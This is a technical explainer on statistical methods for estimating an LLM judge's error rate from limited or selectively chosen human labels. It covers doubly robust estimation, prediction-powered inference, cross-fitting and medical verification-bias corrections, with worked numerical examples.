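Lenders have long had to choose between reweighting and outcome modelling when they estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) found that extrapolation, a form of outcome modelling, could produce credit scores with smaller gaps between groups than reweighting did. This result concerns building scores, so it doesn't settle which method measures error better.

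The *doubly robust estimator* uses both methods. Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic (2021), in *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean*, trace it to work by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994. Its formula is

(1/N) × Σ { m(xᵢ) + (Lᵢ / ρ̂(xᵢ)) × (h(eᵢ) − m(xᵢ)) },

where ρ̂(x) is the labelling probability that the developer uses, which may differ from the true ρ(x). The first term is the model's prediction for every output. The second takes the model's misses on labelled outputs, weights them so that they stand for the unlabelled ones, and adds them to the total. Prediction-powered inference is a close relative that uses ready-made predictions and, in its original form, gives every label the same weight.

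The table shows what happens in the example if the developer ignores difficulty in the error model, the labelling model, or both. An error model that ignores difficulty predicts a 2.7% error rate for every output, and a labelling model that ignores it assigns every output a 16.4% probability of being labelled.

| Error model | Labelling probabilities | Outcome modelling alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
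|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Ignores difficulty | Right | 2.7% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Right | Ignore difficulty | 7.6% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| Ignores difficulty | Ignore difficulty | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

In the second row, the model predicts about 43 errors among the 1,600 easy labels and one among the 40 hard labels, but the reviewers found 32 and 12. After weighting, these differences add 4.9 points to the prediction of 2.7%. In the third row, the weights are wrong, but the differences sum to zero within each group, so they add nothing to the prediction after weighting.

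The algebra is short. On average, an output with record x contributes m(x) + (ρ(x)/ρ̂(x)) × (μ(x) − m(x)). Subtracting the true value μ(x) leaves

(ρ(x)/ρ̂(x) − 1) × (μ(x) − m(x)),

and the bias of the estimator is the average of this product over all outputs. The first factor is zero if the labelling probabilities are right, and the second is zero if the error model is right. The product also helps when both are slightly wrong. Suppose the model predicts a 20% error rate on hard outputs instead of 30%, and the developer thinks reviewers labelled 2.5% of them instead of 2%. Outcome modelling alone then gives 5.6%, weighting alone gives 6.4%, and the doubly robust estimator gives 7.2%.

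The labels used to check the model should not be ones it trained on. If a flexible model memorises its training labels, its errors on those outputs will be zero, and the correction will vanish however bad its other predictions are. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by *cross-fitting*. They split the data into several parts, and for each part they use a model trained only on the others.

The doubly robust estimator can also be more precise than weighting. In Kim's variance formula, a labelled output adds noise in proportion to (1/ρ − 1) times the squared difference between the model's prediction and the actual value. Plain weighting is equivalent to using a model that always predicts zero, so that difference is the full size of each error. If a separate random draw decides whether each output is labelled, the standard error in the example is about 1.7 points with plain weighting and 1.5 with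 the doubly robust estimator. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* explains that the doubly robust estimator is at least as efficient as weighting alone when both models are right.

The better a model predicts human ratings, the fewer human ratings are needed. Kim calculates that if an LLM judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human ratings combined with the judge's ratings of 2,000 outputs are as informative as 200 human ratings alone. This reduction depends on knowing how well the judge predicts human ratings, which can vary within a single project. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLM judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the conversation.

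### Estimating the labelling probabilities

If software chose the outputs for review by a fixed rule, the developer can read ρ from the log. The doubly robust estimator is then unbiased even if the error model is useless, as long as cross-fitting keeps the model separate from the labels used to check it. Kim recommends planning evaluations this way. Kim also criticises the common practice of comparing a judge with experts on a convenience sample, then discarding the experts' ratings once the agreement looks high enough.

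When reviewers picked the outputs themselves, the analyst has to estimate ρ afterwards by comparing the records of labelled and unlabelled outputs. This is easy with two groups, and estimating ρ can help even when it is known. Suppose 50 hard outputs are labelled by chance instead of the expected 40, and 15 of the 50 are errors. The planned weight of 50 gives an estimated error rate of 9.1%. The reviewers actually labelled 2.5% of the hard outputs, which implies a weight of 40 and brings the estimate back to 7.6%.

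With many features, the developer needs a model of the reviewers' choices, and that model can be wrong. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes how Alonzo and Margaret Pepe tested the effect of wrong models for medical tests whose results doctors had checked for only some patients. A wrong model of who gets checked biased the weighted estimates, and a wrong model of disease biased the imputed ones. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased if either model was right.

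If only one of the two models is correct, the estimate still approaches the truth as the data grow, but its confidence interval may not be trustworthy. Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* that a trustworthy interval then requires the correct model to converge on the truth quickly, which usually means using a simple model with few parameters. A flexible model of long texts is unlikely to converge that fast. If both models are correct, each can converge more slowly, because only the product of their errors matters.

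Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on AI evaluations in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. They wanted to estimate the average human rating of a system's outputs in deployment, but the available ratings came from a different mix of raters and conversations, and some raters dropped out. They simulated this selection on three datasets so that they would know the true average. One dataset was entirely synthetic, PRISM had real conversations with GPT-5 ratings in place of human ratings, and DICES had real conversations with human safety ratings. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

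| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting with estimated weights | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Outcome modelling | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Weighting alone sometimes gave a worse estimate than the plain average. On PRISM's scale of 1 to 100, the weighted estimate was off by 25 points on average, while the plain average was off by 1.3. One likely reason is that the researchers' formula divides by the number of outputs, not by the sum of the weights. If the estimated weights are 30% too small overall, the estimate is also 30% too low. The doubly robust estimator applies the same faulty weights only to the model's prediction errors, which are much smaller than the ratings.

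The last two rows differ in how the researchers found the weights. The usual approach fits one model for how the two populations differ and another for who completes a rating, then divides the first by the second. Small errors in the denominator become large errors in the weight. Guerdan and colleagues instead learn the weight w(x) in one step. In the simpler setting of a single population, their method chooses w to minimise the average of L × w(x)² − 2w(x). For outputs with the same record, that average is ρw² − 2w, which is smallest when w = 1/ρ. The method therefore finds the right weight without dividing by an estimated probability. Its intervals on DICES still contained the truth 86% of the time, not 95%. It also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations.

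### Extreme weights, trimming and vanishing overlap

Even when positivity holds, reweighting can be of little use if some outputs are very unlikely to be labeled. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 outputs are so long that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a label, and that the judge is wrong on all of them. They contribute one percentage point to the true error rate. In about nine audits out of ten, none of them is labeled, and the weighted estimate is a point too low. In most of the remaining audits, exactly one is labeled, and its weight of 1,000 adds ten points to the estimate. These errors average out over many audits, but no single audit gets the contribution of the long outputs right. When none of them is labeled, the confidence interval doesn't reflect the problem, because it is based only on the labels that exist.

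Zhang and colleagues summarise the loss of precision with an *effective sample size*, N divided by the average of 1/ρ over all outputs. In the easy-and-hard example, the average of 1/ρ is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14, so the effective sample size is 10,000/14, or about 714, compared with 1,640 actual labels. This measure depends only on the labelling probabilities, so it does not account for the judge's errors being much less predictable on hard outputs. Because of that difference, the labels give only as much precision as about 320 random ones.

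Developers often deal with large weights by *trimming* them. One way is to cap the weights. With a cap of 20, the 12 hard errors count as 240 instead of 600, and the estimate falls from 7.6% to 4.0%. The hard labels' contribution to the standard error also falls, from 1.4 points to 0.6, so the wrong estimate looks more precise. Another way is to drop outputs whose labelling probability is too low. Dropping the hard outputs gives 2%, which is correct for the easy outputs but is not the error rate for all outputs. A developer who does this should report an error rate of 2% on four-fifths of the outputs and no estimate for the rest.

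Zhang and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Khan and Tamer about a closely related problem, estimating the average effect of a treatment. The proof shows that if analysts know only that selection depends on recorded features and that every selection probability is between 0 and 1, the data may contain too little information for any method to guarantee the usual gain in precision from a larger sample. Many researchers therefore trim and estimate the effect for a narrower population. Zhang and colleagues show that the average effect for the original population can still be estimated if extremely large values of 1/ρ are rare enough.

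Labelling probabilities also shrink when the number of outputs grows but the budget for experts doesn't. This breaks the classical theory's assumption that ρ stays above a fixed minimum however much data arrives. Zhang and colleagues developed a theory for the average that doesn't need this assumption, and Testa and colleagues extended it to quantiles and other quantities. In both, precision depends on the effective sample size, which can hold steady while every labelling probability goes to zero. If the log grows to 10 million outputs and the reviewers still label 1,600 easy and 40 hard ones, the weights rise to 5,000 and 50,000, but the effective sample size is still 714. The balance of labels between the groups matters more. If only 4 of the 1,640 labels go to hard outputs, the effective sample size is 96, whether the log holds 10,000 outputs or 10 million.

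Tiny probabilities are hard to estimate, though. Zhang and colleagues suggest a logistic model that handles the overall share of labelled outputs separately, so the rest of the model only has to estimate which outputs reviewers favour. Testa and colleagues warn that as ρ shrinks, a few heavily weighted outputs can dominate the estimate, and the normal approximation behind the usual confidence interval may then be poor.

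### Reviewers who skip the worst outputs

None of these methods helps if labels are missing not at random. Suppose the reviewers still label 1,600 easy outputs and 40 hard ones, but skip the most confused hard ones, where the judge errs most. They now find 4 errors among the 40 hard outputs instead of 12, a rate of 10% instead of 30%. The unchanged weights give an estimate of 32 × 5 + 4 × 50 = 360 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 3.6%. The 95% confidence interval, about 1.7% to 5.5%, excludes the true rate of 7.6%.

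The developer cannot tell from the data that the estimate is wrong, because the same labels could have come from a judge that did err on 10% of hard outputs and reviewers who skipped nothing. The reviewers labelled the expected share of each group, and after weighting, the labelled outputs have exactly the same mix of easy and hard outputs as the population. An outcome model that predicts 2% for easy outputs and 10% for hard ones fits the labels perfectly. The doubly robust estimator also gives 3.6%, but this agreement between the methods does not show that the estimate is right.

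The right weights exist, but to calculate them the developer would have to know how many hard outputs the judge got wrong, which is what the audit was meant to discover. The reviewers labelled about 0.7% of the hard outputs that the judge got wrong and 2.6% of those it got right, so each labelled hard error should count 150 times, which scales the 4 labelled errors up to the true total of 600. Alonzo describes a family of models in which a chosen function sets how strongly the chance of a check depends on the true result. Setting that function to zero gives missing at random, but an analyst can't use the data to test that choice against the others. An analyst who cannot defend a single choice can report a range of answers instead.

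Reweighting can also overestimate the error rate. Alonzo gives the counts from a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test for heart disease. Doctors checked 50 of the 80 abnormal results with angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and found 7 false alarms. They checked only 28 of the 407 normal results and found that 15 of those patients had heart disease. The test was wrong for 22 of the 78 patients they checked, or 28%. Weighting each group up to its full size raises the estimated error rate to 47%, because each checked patient with a normal result counts as about 14.5 patients. But those 28 patients, like the catheterised patients with normal ECGs described earlier, were probably sicker than the other 379. If they were, 47% is too high and may be further from the true rate than the unweighted 28%.

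## What does prediction-powered inference add when gold labels are few?

Reweighting can remove the bias from a skewed choice of which items to label, but it makes the estimate less precise, and experts are usually too expensive for the developer to make up the loss with more labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses proxy scores, which cost almost nothing, to get a more precise estimate from the same labels. It works well when the target is the average gold label but helps much less when the target is the proxy's own error. In its original form, it also assumes that the labeled items are a random sample.

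### Estimating the average gold label

Suppose again that a judge scores 10,000 medical answers from 0 to 10 and doctors score 400 of them, this time picked at random. The developer wants to know the average score that the doctors would give to all 10,000. Averaging the doctors' 400 scores gives an unbiased but imprecise answer. Averaging the judge's 10,000 scores gives a precise answer that is off by the judge's mean error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. In the terms used here, their estimate of the average gold label is

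(average r over all outputs) − (average of r − v over labelled outputs).

The first term is the judge's average score. The second, called the rectifier, is the average proxy error on the labelled answers. If the judge averages 7.2 over all answers and overrates the labelled ones by 0.9 on average, the estimate is 7.2 − 0.9 = 6.3. This is an old formula, known in survey statistics as the difference estimator. It doesn't require the judge to be accurate. A judge that overrates every answer by three points is as useful as one with no bias, because subtracting the rectifier removes the three points.

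(Strictly, the original version averages r over the unlabelled outputs only, while many later ones use all outputs. Song and colleagues explain that this makes almost no difference when labels are random and few.)

The gain in precision depends on how much the errors vary. With n labels and N outputs in total, the variance of the PPI estimate is approximately

σ²(r − v)/n + σ²(r)/N,

compared with σ²(v)/n for the labels alone, where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. N is large, so the second term is small, and PPI is more precise if the judge's errors vary less than the doctors' scores do. Suppose that the judge's scores and the doctors' scores each have a standard deviation of 2 points, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The errors then have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The labels alone give a standard error of 0.10, and PPI reduces it to about 0.066, which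 would otherwise take about 900 labels.

A poor judge makes the estimate less precise. If the correlation is 0.3, the judge's errors vary more than the doctors' scores, and the standard error rises to 0.12. According to Song and colleagues, PPI improves on the labels alone only if the variance of the judge's scores is less than twice their covariance with the doctors' scores. When the two sets of scores are equally spread out, as here, the correlation must be above 0.5.

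PPI++, a later refinement, avoids this problem by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the judge. Its estimate is

(average v over labelled outputs) + λ × (average r over all outputs − average r over labelled outputs).

If the judge scored the labelled answers higher than the rest, the labelled answers are probably a little better than average, so the formula lowers the doctors' average to compensate. The PPI weight, λ, sets the size of this adjustment. A λ of 1 gives the original PPI, and a λ of 0 uses the labels alone. The estimate is most precise when λ is the covariance of v and r divided by the variance of r, which is how many points the doctors' score tends to rise for each extra point from the judge. In the example, this λ is 0.8 for the better judge and 0.3 for the worse one, and the standard errors fall to 0.062 and 0.096, both now below 0.10.

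Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of labels,

n / (1 − R² × (1 − n/N)),

where R is the correlation between judge and human scores. For the better judge, 400 labels are worth about 1,040. The same paper has an example with real essays. Six language models graded 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and a standard test on their averaged grades found a highly significant difference between topics (p ≈ 0.0002). Trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Arawjo then drew 30 human scores per topic at random, 300 times over. A version of the test corrected with PPI found a difference in 5% of the draws, which is the false-alarm rate that the test is meant to have. Human scores alone would also have produced few false alarms, so the benefit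 of adding the models' grades is a better chance of detecting real differences. In the draw that Arawjo describes in detail, 30 human scores per topic were worth about 47.

### When the target is the proxy's own error

A developer who is auditing the judge wants to know its mean error, which is the average of r minus the average of v. The first average is known for all 10,000 answers, so it seems natural to estimate the second with PPI and subtract. With λ = 1, this gives

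(average r over all) − [(average r over all) − (average of r − v over labelled)] = average of r − v over labelled.

The judge's average over all answers cancels. The developer is left with the mean error on the 400 labelled answers, as if the judge had never scored the other 9,600. With any other λ, the same subtraction gives

(average of r − v over labelled) + (1 − λ) × (average r over all − average r over labelled).

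Suppose the judge averages 7.2 over all answers and 7.3 over the labelled ones, and the doctors average 6.4 on the labelled ones. The mean error on labelled answers is 0.9. With λ = 0.8, the estimated mean error over all answers is 0.9 + 0.2 × (7.2 − 7.3) = 0.88. With λ = 0, it is 0.8. The adjustment is useful only if the judge's error tends to be larger at some scores than at others, because otherwise the gap between the judge's two averages can't help predict the error.

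The scores from the judge with a correlation of 0.8 explain 64% of the variation in the doctors' scores but only 10% of the variation in the judge's own errors. The 400 labels that were worth about 1,040 for estimating the doctors' average are therefore worth only about 440 for estimating the judge's mean error. If the doctors' scores rose by exactly one point for each point from the judge, the best λ would be 1 and the gain would be zero. The judge with a correlation of 0.3 gains more because its high scores are mostly exaggerations, and its 400 labels are worth about 600. But its errors vary so much that the estimate of its mean error is still less precise than for the better judge.

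How much PPI helps with an audit of a judge depends on the correlation between the judge's error and whatever the developer uses to predict that error. A high correlation between the judge and human experts is therefore a poor guide to how much PPI will help.

### Using a separate predictor of error

To gain more, the developer needs something else that predicts where the judge goes wrong. Let g(x) be a prediction of h(e), where x is the record of an output and h(e) is the function of error to be averaged, as in the previous section. The general estimate is

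(average h(e) over labelled outputs) + λ × (average g over all outputs − average g over labelled outputs).

The effective number of labels follows from Arawjo's formula, with R now the correlation between g(x) and h(e).

A second judge can supply the predictions. For pass-or-fail grades, g can be 1 when the two judges disagree and 0 when they agree. Suppose the first judge is wrong on 12% of answers, and the second disagrees with it on 80% of those and on 5% of the rest. The judges then disagree on 14% of all answers. If they disagree on 15% of the labelled answers, the sample probably contains slightly too many errors. The best λ is about 0.66, so a measured error rate of 12% becomes 12% + 0.66 × (14% − 15%), or about 11.3%. The standard error falls from 1.6 percentage points to 1.2, so the 400 labels give about the same precision as 760 labels would without the second judge.

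*Beyond Consensus* found that judges often make the same mistakes. If the second judge disagrees on only 30% of the first judge's errors, the 400 labels give about the same precision as 440 labels used alone. Shared mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the experts label a random sample that includes answers on which the judges agree. If the experts labeled only the disagreements, they would never see the mistakes the judges share.

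The record may contain other useful information, including the audited proxy's own score. A classifier that passes everything above 0.5 is probably wrong more often at 0.51 than at 0.99, and a prediction based on a curve can use this even if the straight-line adjustment with λ cannot. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use such information to compare a medical classifier's accuracy across groups of patients. Within each group, they fit a regression that predicts the true diagnosis from the classifier's score and other information about the patient, then average the predictions over the patients without a confirmed diagnosis. They always include the score and the pass-or-fail verdict in the regression, which makes the prediction errors on the labelled patients average approximately zero, both overall and among those with a positive verdict.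 The estimates therefore approach the truth even if the regression has the wrong shape.

In two audits, one of health records and one of medical images, the method reduced the variance by about 50%, roughly the effect of doubling the number of labels. That reduction is much larger than the 10% in the example above, although the audits estimated a difference between groups of patients. Gao and Gronsbell also assume that the labels are a random sample.

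Cross-fitting, described in the previous section, keeps a predictor apart from the labels that later correct it. Song and colleagues measured what happens without it, using their housing data. They trained a model to predict prices from 1,000 outside records and the same 1,000 labelled records they later used for PPI. For three of the four coefficients, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time. The intervals were about a third as wide as those from the labels alone, so the analysis looked very precise. When the model trained only on the outside records, coverage returned to about 90%.

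Arawjo warns that developers can make this mistake without training anything, by reading the judge's disagreements with the gold labels, rewording its prompt, and then reusing those labels to measure its error. The reworded judge will do better on the answers that prompted the change than on others, so its measured error will be too low.

### Labels that are not a random sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that labelled and unlabelled outputs are independent random draws from one population. Chen and colleagues list PPI and PPI++ among the methods that require labels to be missing completely at random. If the outputs to label are not chosen at random, the errors on labelled outputs differ from those on the rest, and the correction is wrong.

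PPI can still be biased when the gold labels are not a random sample. In the easy-and-hard example, reviewers measured an error rate of 2.7% when the true rate was 7.6%. Suppose a second judge disagrees with the first on 4% of the 8,000 easy outputs and 20% of the 2,000 hard ones. The disagreement rate is then 7.2% over all outputs and 4.4% over the labelled ones, so PPI with λ = 1 gives 2.7% + 7.2% − 4.4%, or 5.5%. This removes some of the bias because the second judge also disagrees more often on hard outputs, but the formula doesn't guarantee that all of the bias is removed. If the disagreement rate were the same on labelled outputs as on all outputs, the estimate would stay at 2.7%.

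Known labelling probabilities solve this problem when labels are missing at random and positivity holds. The developer applies inverse probability weighting to both labelled averages. With Lᵢ again marking the labelled outputs, the estimate becomes

(1/N) × Σ Lᵢ h(eᵢ)/ρ(xᵢ) + λ × [(1/N) × Σ g(xᵢ) − (1/N) × Σ Lᵢ g(xᵢ)/ρ(xᵢ)].

In the example, the weighted error rate is 7.6% and the weighted disagreement rate is 7.2%. The disagreement rate over all outputs is also 7.2%, so the bracket is zero on average and the estimate is 7.6% for any fixed λ. With λ = 1, this is the doubly robust estimator with a ready-made error model. Chen and colleagues choose the PPI weights so that, in large samples, the estimate is at least as precise as weighting alone, however poor the predictions are. Developers can also set unequal labelling probabilities on purpose, which is the idea behind active inference. (If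 the share of good outputs differs between labelled and unlabelled data, the developer needs another correction, which the next section covers.)

When labels are missing not at random, recorded features are not enough to calculate the weights, and PPI fails too. In the housing simulation described at the start, Song and colleagues made homes more likely to be labelled if their price was above a cutoff, either the 60th or the 80th percentile. With the 80th-percentile cutoff and a tenfold preference, the most expensive fifth of homes would make up about 71% of a small labelled set.

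All six methods in the comparison were biased, including PPI++ and the versions that use cross-fitting, and moving the cutoff had no consistent effect on the bias. PPI failed for the same reason as the ordinary analysis. It estimates prediction errors mainly from expensive homes and applies the result to cheap ones. The targets were regression coefficients, which combine prices with other variables, so the size of the bias doesn't carry over to a judge's mean error.

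### How often PPI gives a false alarm under selection

Arawjo tested a wider range of cases while developing evalstats, a software package that applies PPI to LLM judges. Arawjo simulated groups of outputs with no true difference in quality, scored them with biased and noisy judges, and counted how often a test found a difference anyway. A test run at the usual 5% level should do so 5% of the time. Some simulations drew the human labels at random, while others imitated reviewers who choose suspicious or borderline outputs, with either mild or strong selection. The simulations with non-random labels covered 4,092 scenarios for each of nine tests, with 200 repeats of each scenario.

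The table gives false-alarm rates for four of the nine tests, all corrected with PPI.

| Test | Random labels, average | Non-random labels, average | Non-random labels, worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on two separate groups | 4.7% | 6.3% | 21% |
| Paired t-test (same items in both conditions) | 5.3% | 5.4% | 22% |
| Kruskal–Wallis (ranks, several separate groups) | 5.2% | 5.4% | 28.5% |
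| Friedman (ranks, same items in every condition) | 5.1% | 6.1% | 59% |

Running the same tests on raw judge scores gave false alarms about 15% to 17% of the time, so PPI was better on average even with non-random labels. Arawjo concludes that PPI is still worth using when random sampling is impossible, provided that researchers disclose the problem and prefer paired tests. But PPI did badly in some scenarios. With only 200 repeats per scenario, the highest false-alarm rate among several thousand scenarios would reach about 11% by chance alone. The highest rates with random labels were close to that, at 10% to 12.5%, but with non-random labels they were 18% or more for every test.

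The averages are also less reassuring for someone auditing a judge, because these tests compare groups. If reviewers choose borderline outputs to label more often in every group, much of the resulting bias cancels when the test subtracts one group from another. This bias does not cancel in a judge's mean error or error rate, because each comes from a single set of outputs.

For estimates of a single average, evalstats has a safeguard that looks for signs of selection. It compares the judge's average score on labelled and unlabelled outputs and divides the gap by its standard error to get z. It then calculates

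k = max(0, z² − 1) and s = k/(k + 3),

and replaces λ with (1 − s) × λ + s. Under random labelling z² averages 1, so an ordinary gap changes λ little or not at all. A larger gap moves λ toward 1. At z = 2, s is one half. At z = 3, s is 8/11, and a λ of 0.8 becomes about 0.95.

Moving λ toward 1 reduces reliance on the average gold label in the labelled set, which is suspect if the set is skewed. Arawjo reports that this change recovers much of the coverage lost to non-random labelling. It helps less when the target is the judge's mean error, because as λ approaches 1, the (1 − λ) term disappears and the estimate becomes the plain average error on labelled outputs. The software would thus detect that high-scoring outputs are overrepresented and then stop adjusting for it. If the judge's errors depend on its scores, reweighting the labels by score would work better.

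Selection can bias the measured error rate without noticeably changing the judge's average score. The doctors who preferred easy questions halved the measured error rate, but the judge's scores were much the same on easy and hard questions, so z would usually be small. The average also stays the same if reviewers replace answers that the judge misgraded with others that have the same scores. A set with too many very high and very low scores can have an ordinary average too. The package also checks the distribution of scores and the position of labelled items in the file, but Arawjo notes that these checks cannot catch everything.

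Small audits also make the check weak. With 30 labels and judge scores that have a standard deviation of 2, the gap has a standard error of about 0.37 points. A true shift of half a point gives a typical z of about 1.4 and an s of only 0.23.

### Very few labels

Even with random labels, PPI is less reliable when there are only a few dozen. PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than using the labels alone only in large samples. The developer has to estimate the best λ from the same labels, and with 15 to 50 of them the estimate is noisy. The standard confidence interval does not account for this noise because it treats λ as known.

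Song and colleagues cite a result by Mani and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats using the n labels alone only if the correlation between prediction and target is above 1/√(n − 2). With 15 labels, the correlation has to be above 0.28, and with 30 it has to be above 0.19. In an audit of the judge, the target is the judge's error. If the only predictor is the judge's own score, and its correlation with the error is 0.1, PPI++ needs more than 102 labels to help. Pass-or-fail errors are far from normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for them.

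One remedy is to pull the noisy λ toward a steadier value. Arawjo found that fixed values didn't work well. Pulling λ toward 1 made estimates with poor judges worse than those from the labels alone. Pulling it toward 0 made too little use of good judges, and it also failed under non-random labelling because it relied too much on the skewed labels. Evalstats therefore resamples the labelled outputs 800 times and recalculates λ each time. It then pulls the original estimate of λ toward the share of resamples in which λ is at least 0.5. The original estimate gets a weight of n/(n + 20), which is 0.5 with 20 labels and 0.95 with 400. The software also widens the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in λ. This loses some power when the judge is very good.

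Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels for each condition and recommends at least 30, partly because Eyre and Madras had found that PPI can do worse than ordinary methods when labels are very scarce. The simulations also suggest that PPI is worthwhile once predictions explain about 40% of the variation in the target, which makes the labels as useful as about 1.5 times as many without PPI. Below 20%, the gain is negligible. The scores from the judge with a correlation of 0.8 explain 64% of the variation in the doctors' scores, well above the 40% threshold, but only 10% of the variation in the judge's own errors.

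A different problem arises when the judge agrees with the experts on every labelled answer. With, say, 30 random labels and no errors, the errors in the sample have no variance, so the formula for the mean error gives an interval of zero width around zero. Arawjo acknowledges that evalstats treats this as perfect agreement, and suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. For pass-or-fail grades, this leaves the estimated mean error at zero but widens the interval to about 9 percentage points on either side. For the error rate, the developer can use an exact calculation instead. A judge that is wrong on 9.5% of answers would still get 30 random ones right about 5% of the time, so 30 labels without an error cannot rule out an error rate that high.

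## Does it matter whether labelling followed the proxy's verdict or the truth?

When a judge can only approve or reject, each labelled output is either good or bad and either approved or rejected, which makes four groups. Two formulas from medical statistics use the counts in these groups to correct for a skewed choice of outputs to label, without requiring the developer to know the labelling probabilities. The Begg–Greenes correction (1983) works if the chance of a label depends only on the judge's verdict, and the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978) works if it depends only on whether the output is truly good. Either correction can be badly wrong when the other's condition holds instead.

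Suppose a judge grades 10,000 outputs, 70% of which are good. It approves 90% of the good outputs (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 70% of the bad ones (a specificity of 0.7).

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6,300 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Bad | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,200 | 2,800 | 10,000 |

The judge is wrong on 1,600 outputs, an error rate of 16%. Its mean error is the share of outputs it approves (72%) minus the share that are good (70%), or +2 percentage points. Without gold labels, the developer knows only the bottom row, but estimating the share of good outputs is enough to estimate the mean error.

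### Labels that follow the verdict

Suppose doctors label a random 10% of the outputs the judge approved and a random 50% of those it rejected. On average, they label 630 good and 90 bad approved outputs, and 350 good and 1,050 bad rejected ones. Only 46% of the labelled outputs are good, because the doctors labelled a much larger share of the rejected ones.

However, 87.5% of the labelled approved outputs are good (630 of 720), the same share as among all approved outputs. The shares match because every approved output has the same chance, a, of getting a label. The labels therefore include a × 6,300 good outputs out of a × 7,200 approved ones, and a cancels. Likewise, 25% of rejected outputs are good, both among the labels and overall.

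The Begg–Greenes correction combines these two shares with the judge's approval rate:

share good = P(approved) × P(good | approved) + P(rejected) × P(good | rejected).

In the example, this gives 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.70, the true share. Bayes' rule then gives the judge's sensitivity. Good approved outputs are 63% of the total and good outputs are 70%, so the sensitivity is 0.63/0.70 = 0.9. The same calculation for bad outputs gives a specificity of 0.21/0.30 = 0.7. (This is inverse probability weighting with the verdict as the only recorded feature. Each approved label counts 10 times and each rejected one twice.)

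Without the correction, the estimated sensitivity is 64% and the estimated specificity is 92%. As in the medical screening example above, the judge seems better at catching bad outputs, and worse at passing good ones, than it is.

The correction is unstable when few items with the less-checked verdict are labelled. In that example, from Cronin and Vickers, the corrected estimate that the scan detects 57% of cancers depended on 5 cancers found in 40 patients with normal scans. If 2 had been found, the estimate would have been 77%, and if none had, 100%. The same paper describes a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The test's reported detection rate after correction was 100%, but one missed case among the checked patients would have reduced it to 70%. Likewise, a developer who labels hundreds of rejected outputs and a handful of approved ones will have a poor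 estimate of how many bad outputs the judge approves.

### Labels that follow the truth

Suppose that 20% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones have labels, whatever the judge's verdict. This can happen when somebody builds a labelled set without looking at the verdicts and includes mostly good outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) that developers often collect labels in advance and reuse them, while the share of good outputs changes from one batch to the next.

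These labels are missing not at random, because ρ depends on the gold label. On average, the labelled sample contains 1,260 good outputs that the judge approved and 140 that it rejected, along with 45 bad outputs that it approved and 105 that it rejected. About 90% of the labelled outputs are good. Among labelled outputs that the judge approved, 97% are good, compared with 87.5% of all approved outputs. Begg–Greenes therefore overestimates the share of good outputs.

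The judge's sensitivity among the labels, 1,260/1,400 = 0.9, and its specificity, 105/150 = 0.7, are both correct. If b is the chance that a good output gets a label, b multiplies both the number of approved good outputs and the total number of good outputs, so it cancels out of the sensitivity. The chance that a bad output gets a label cancels out of the specificity in the same way.

The Rogan–Gladen correction works backwards from these two rates. The judge approves some good outputs and some bad ones, so

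approval rate = share good × sensitivity + (1 − share good) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the share of good outputs gives

share good = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the share of good outputs is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. The judge is wrong on 10% of the good outputs and 30% of the bad ones, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16.

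The denominator, Youden's J, is the judge's approval rate for good outputs minus its approval rate for bad ones, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If a judge approved both equally often, J would be zero and the judge's verdicts would contain no information about quality.

### What happens with the wrong correction

Lee and colleagues list five ways to estimate the share of good outputs and the condition each one requires. The table adds each method's results in the two examples.

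| Estimate | What must match | Labels follow the verdict | Labels follow the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval rate | Approval rate and true share of good outputs | 72% | 72% |
| Labels alone | Share of good outputs in the labelled and full sets | 46% | 90% |
| PPI with λ = 1, unweighted | Judge's errors in the labelled and full sets | 84% | 78% |
| Begg–Greenes | Share of good outputs for each verdict | 70% | 86% |
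| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 114% | 70% |

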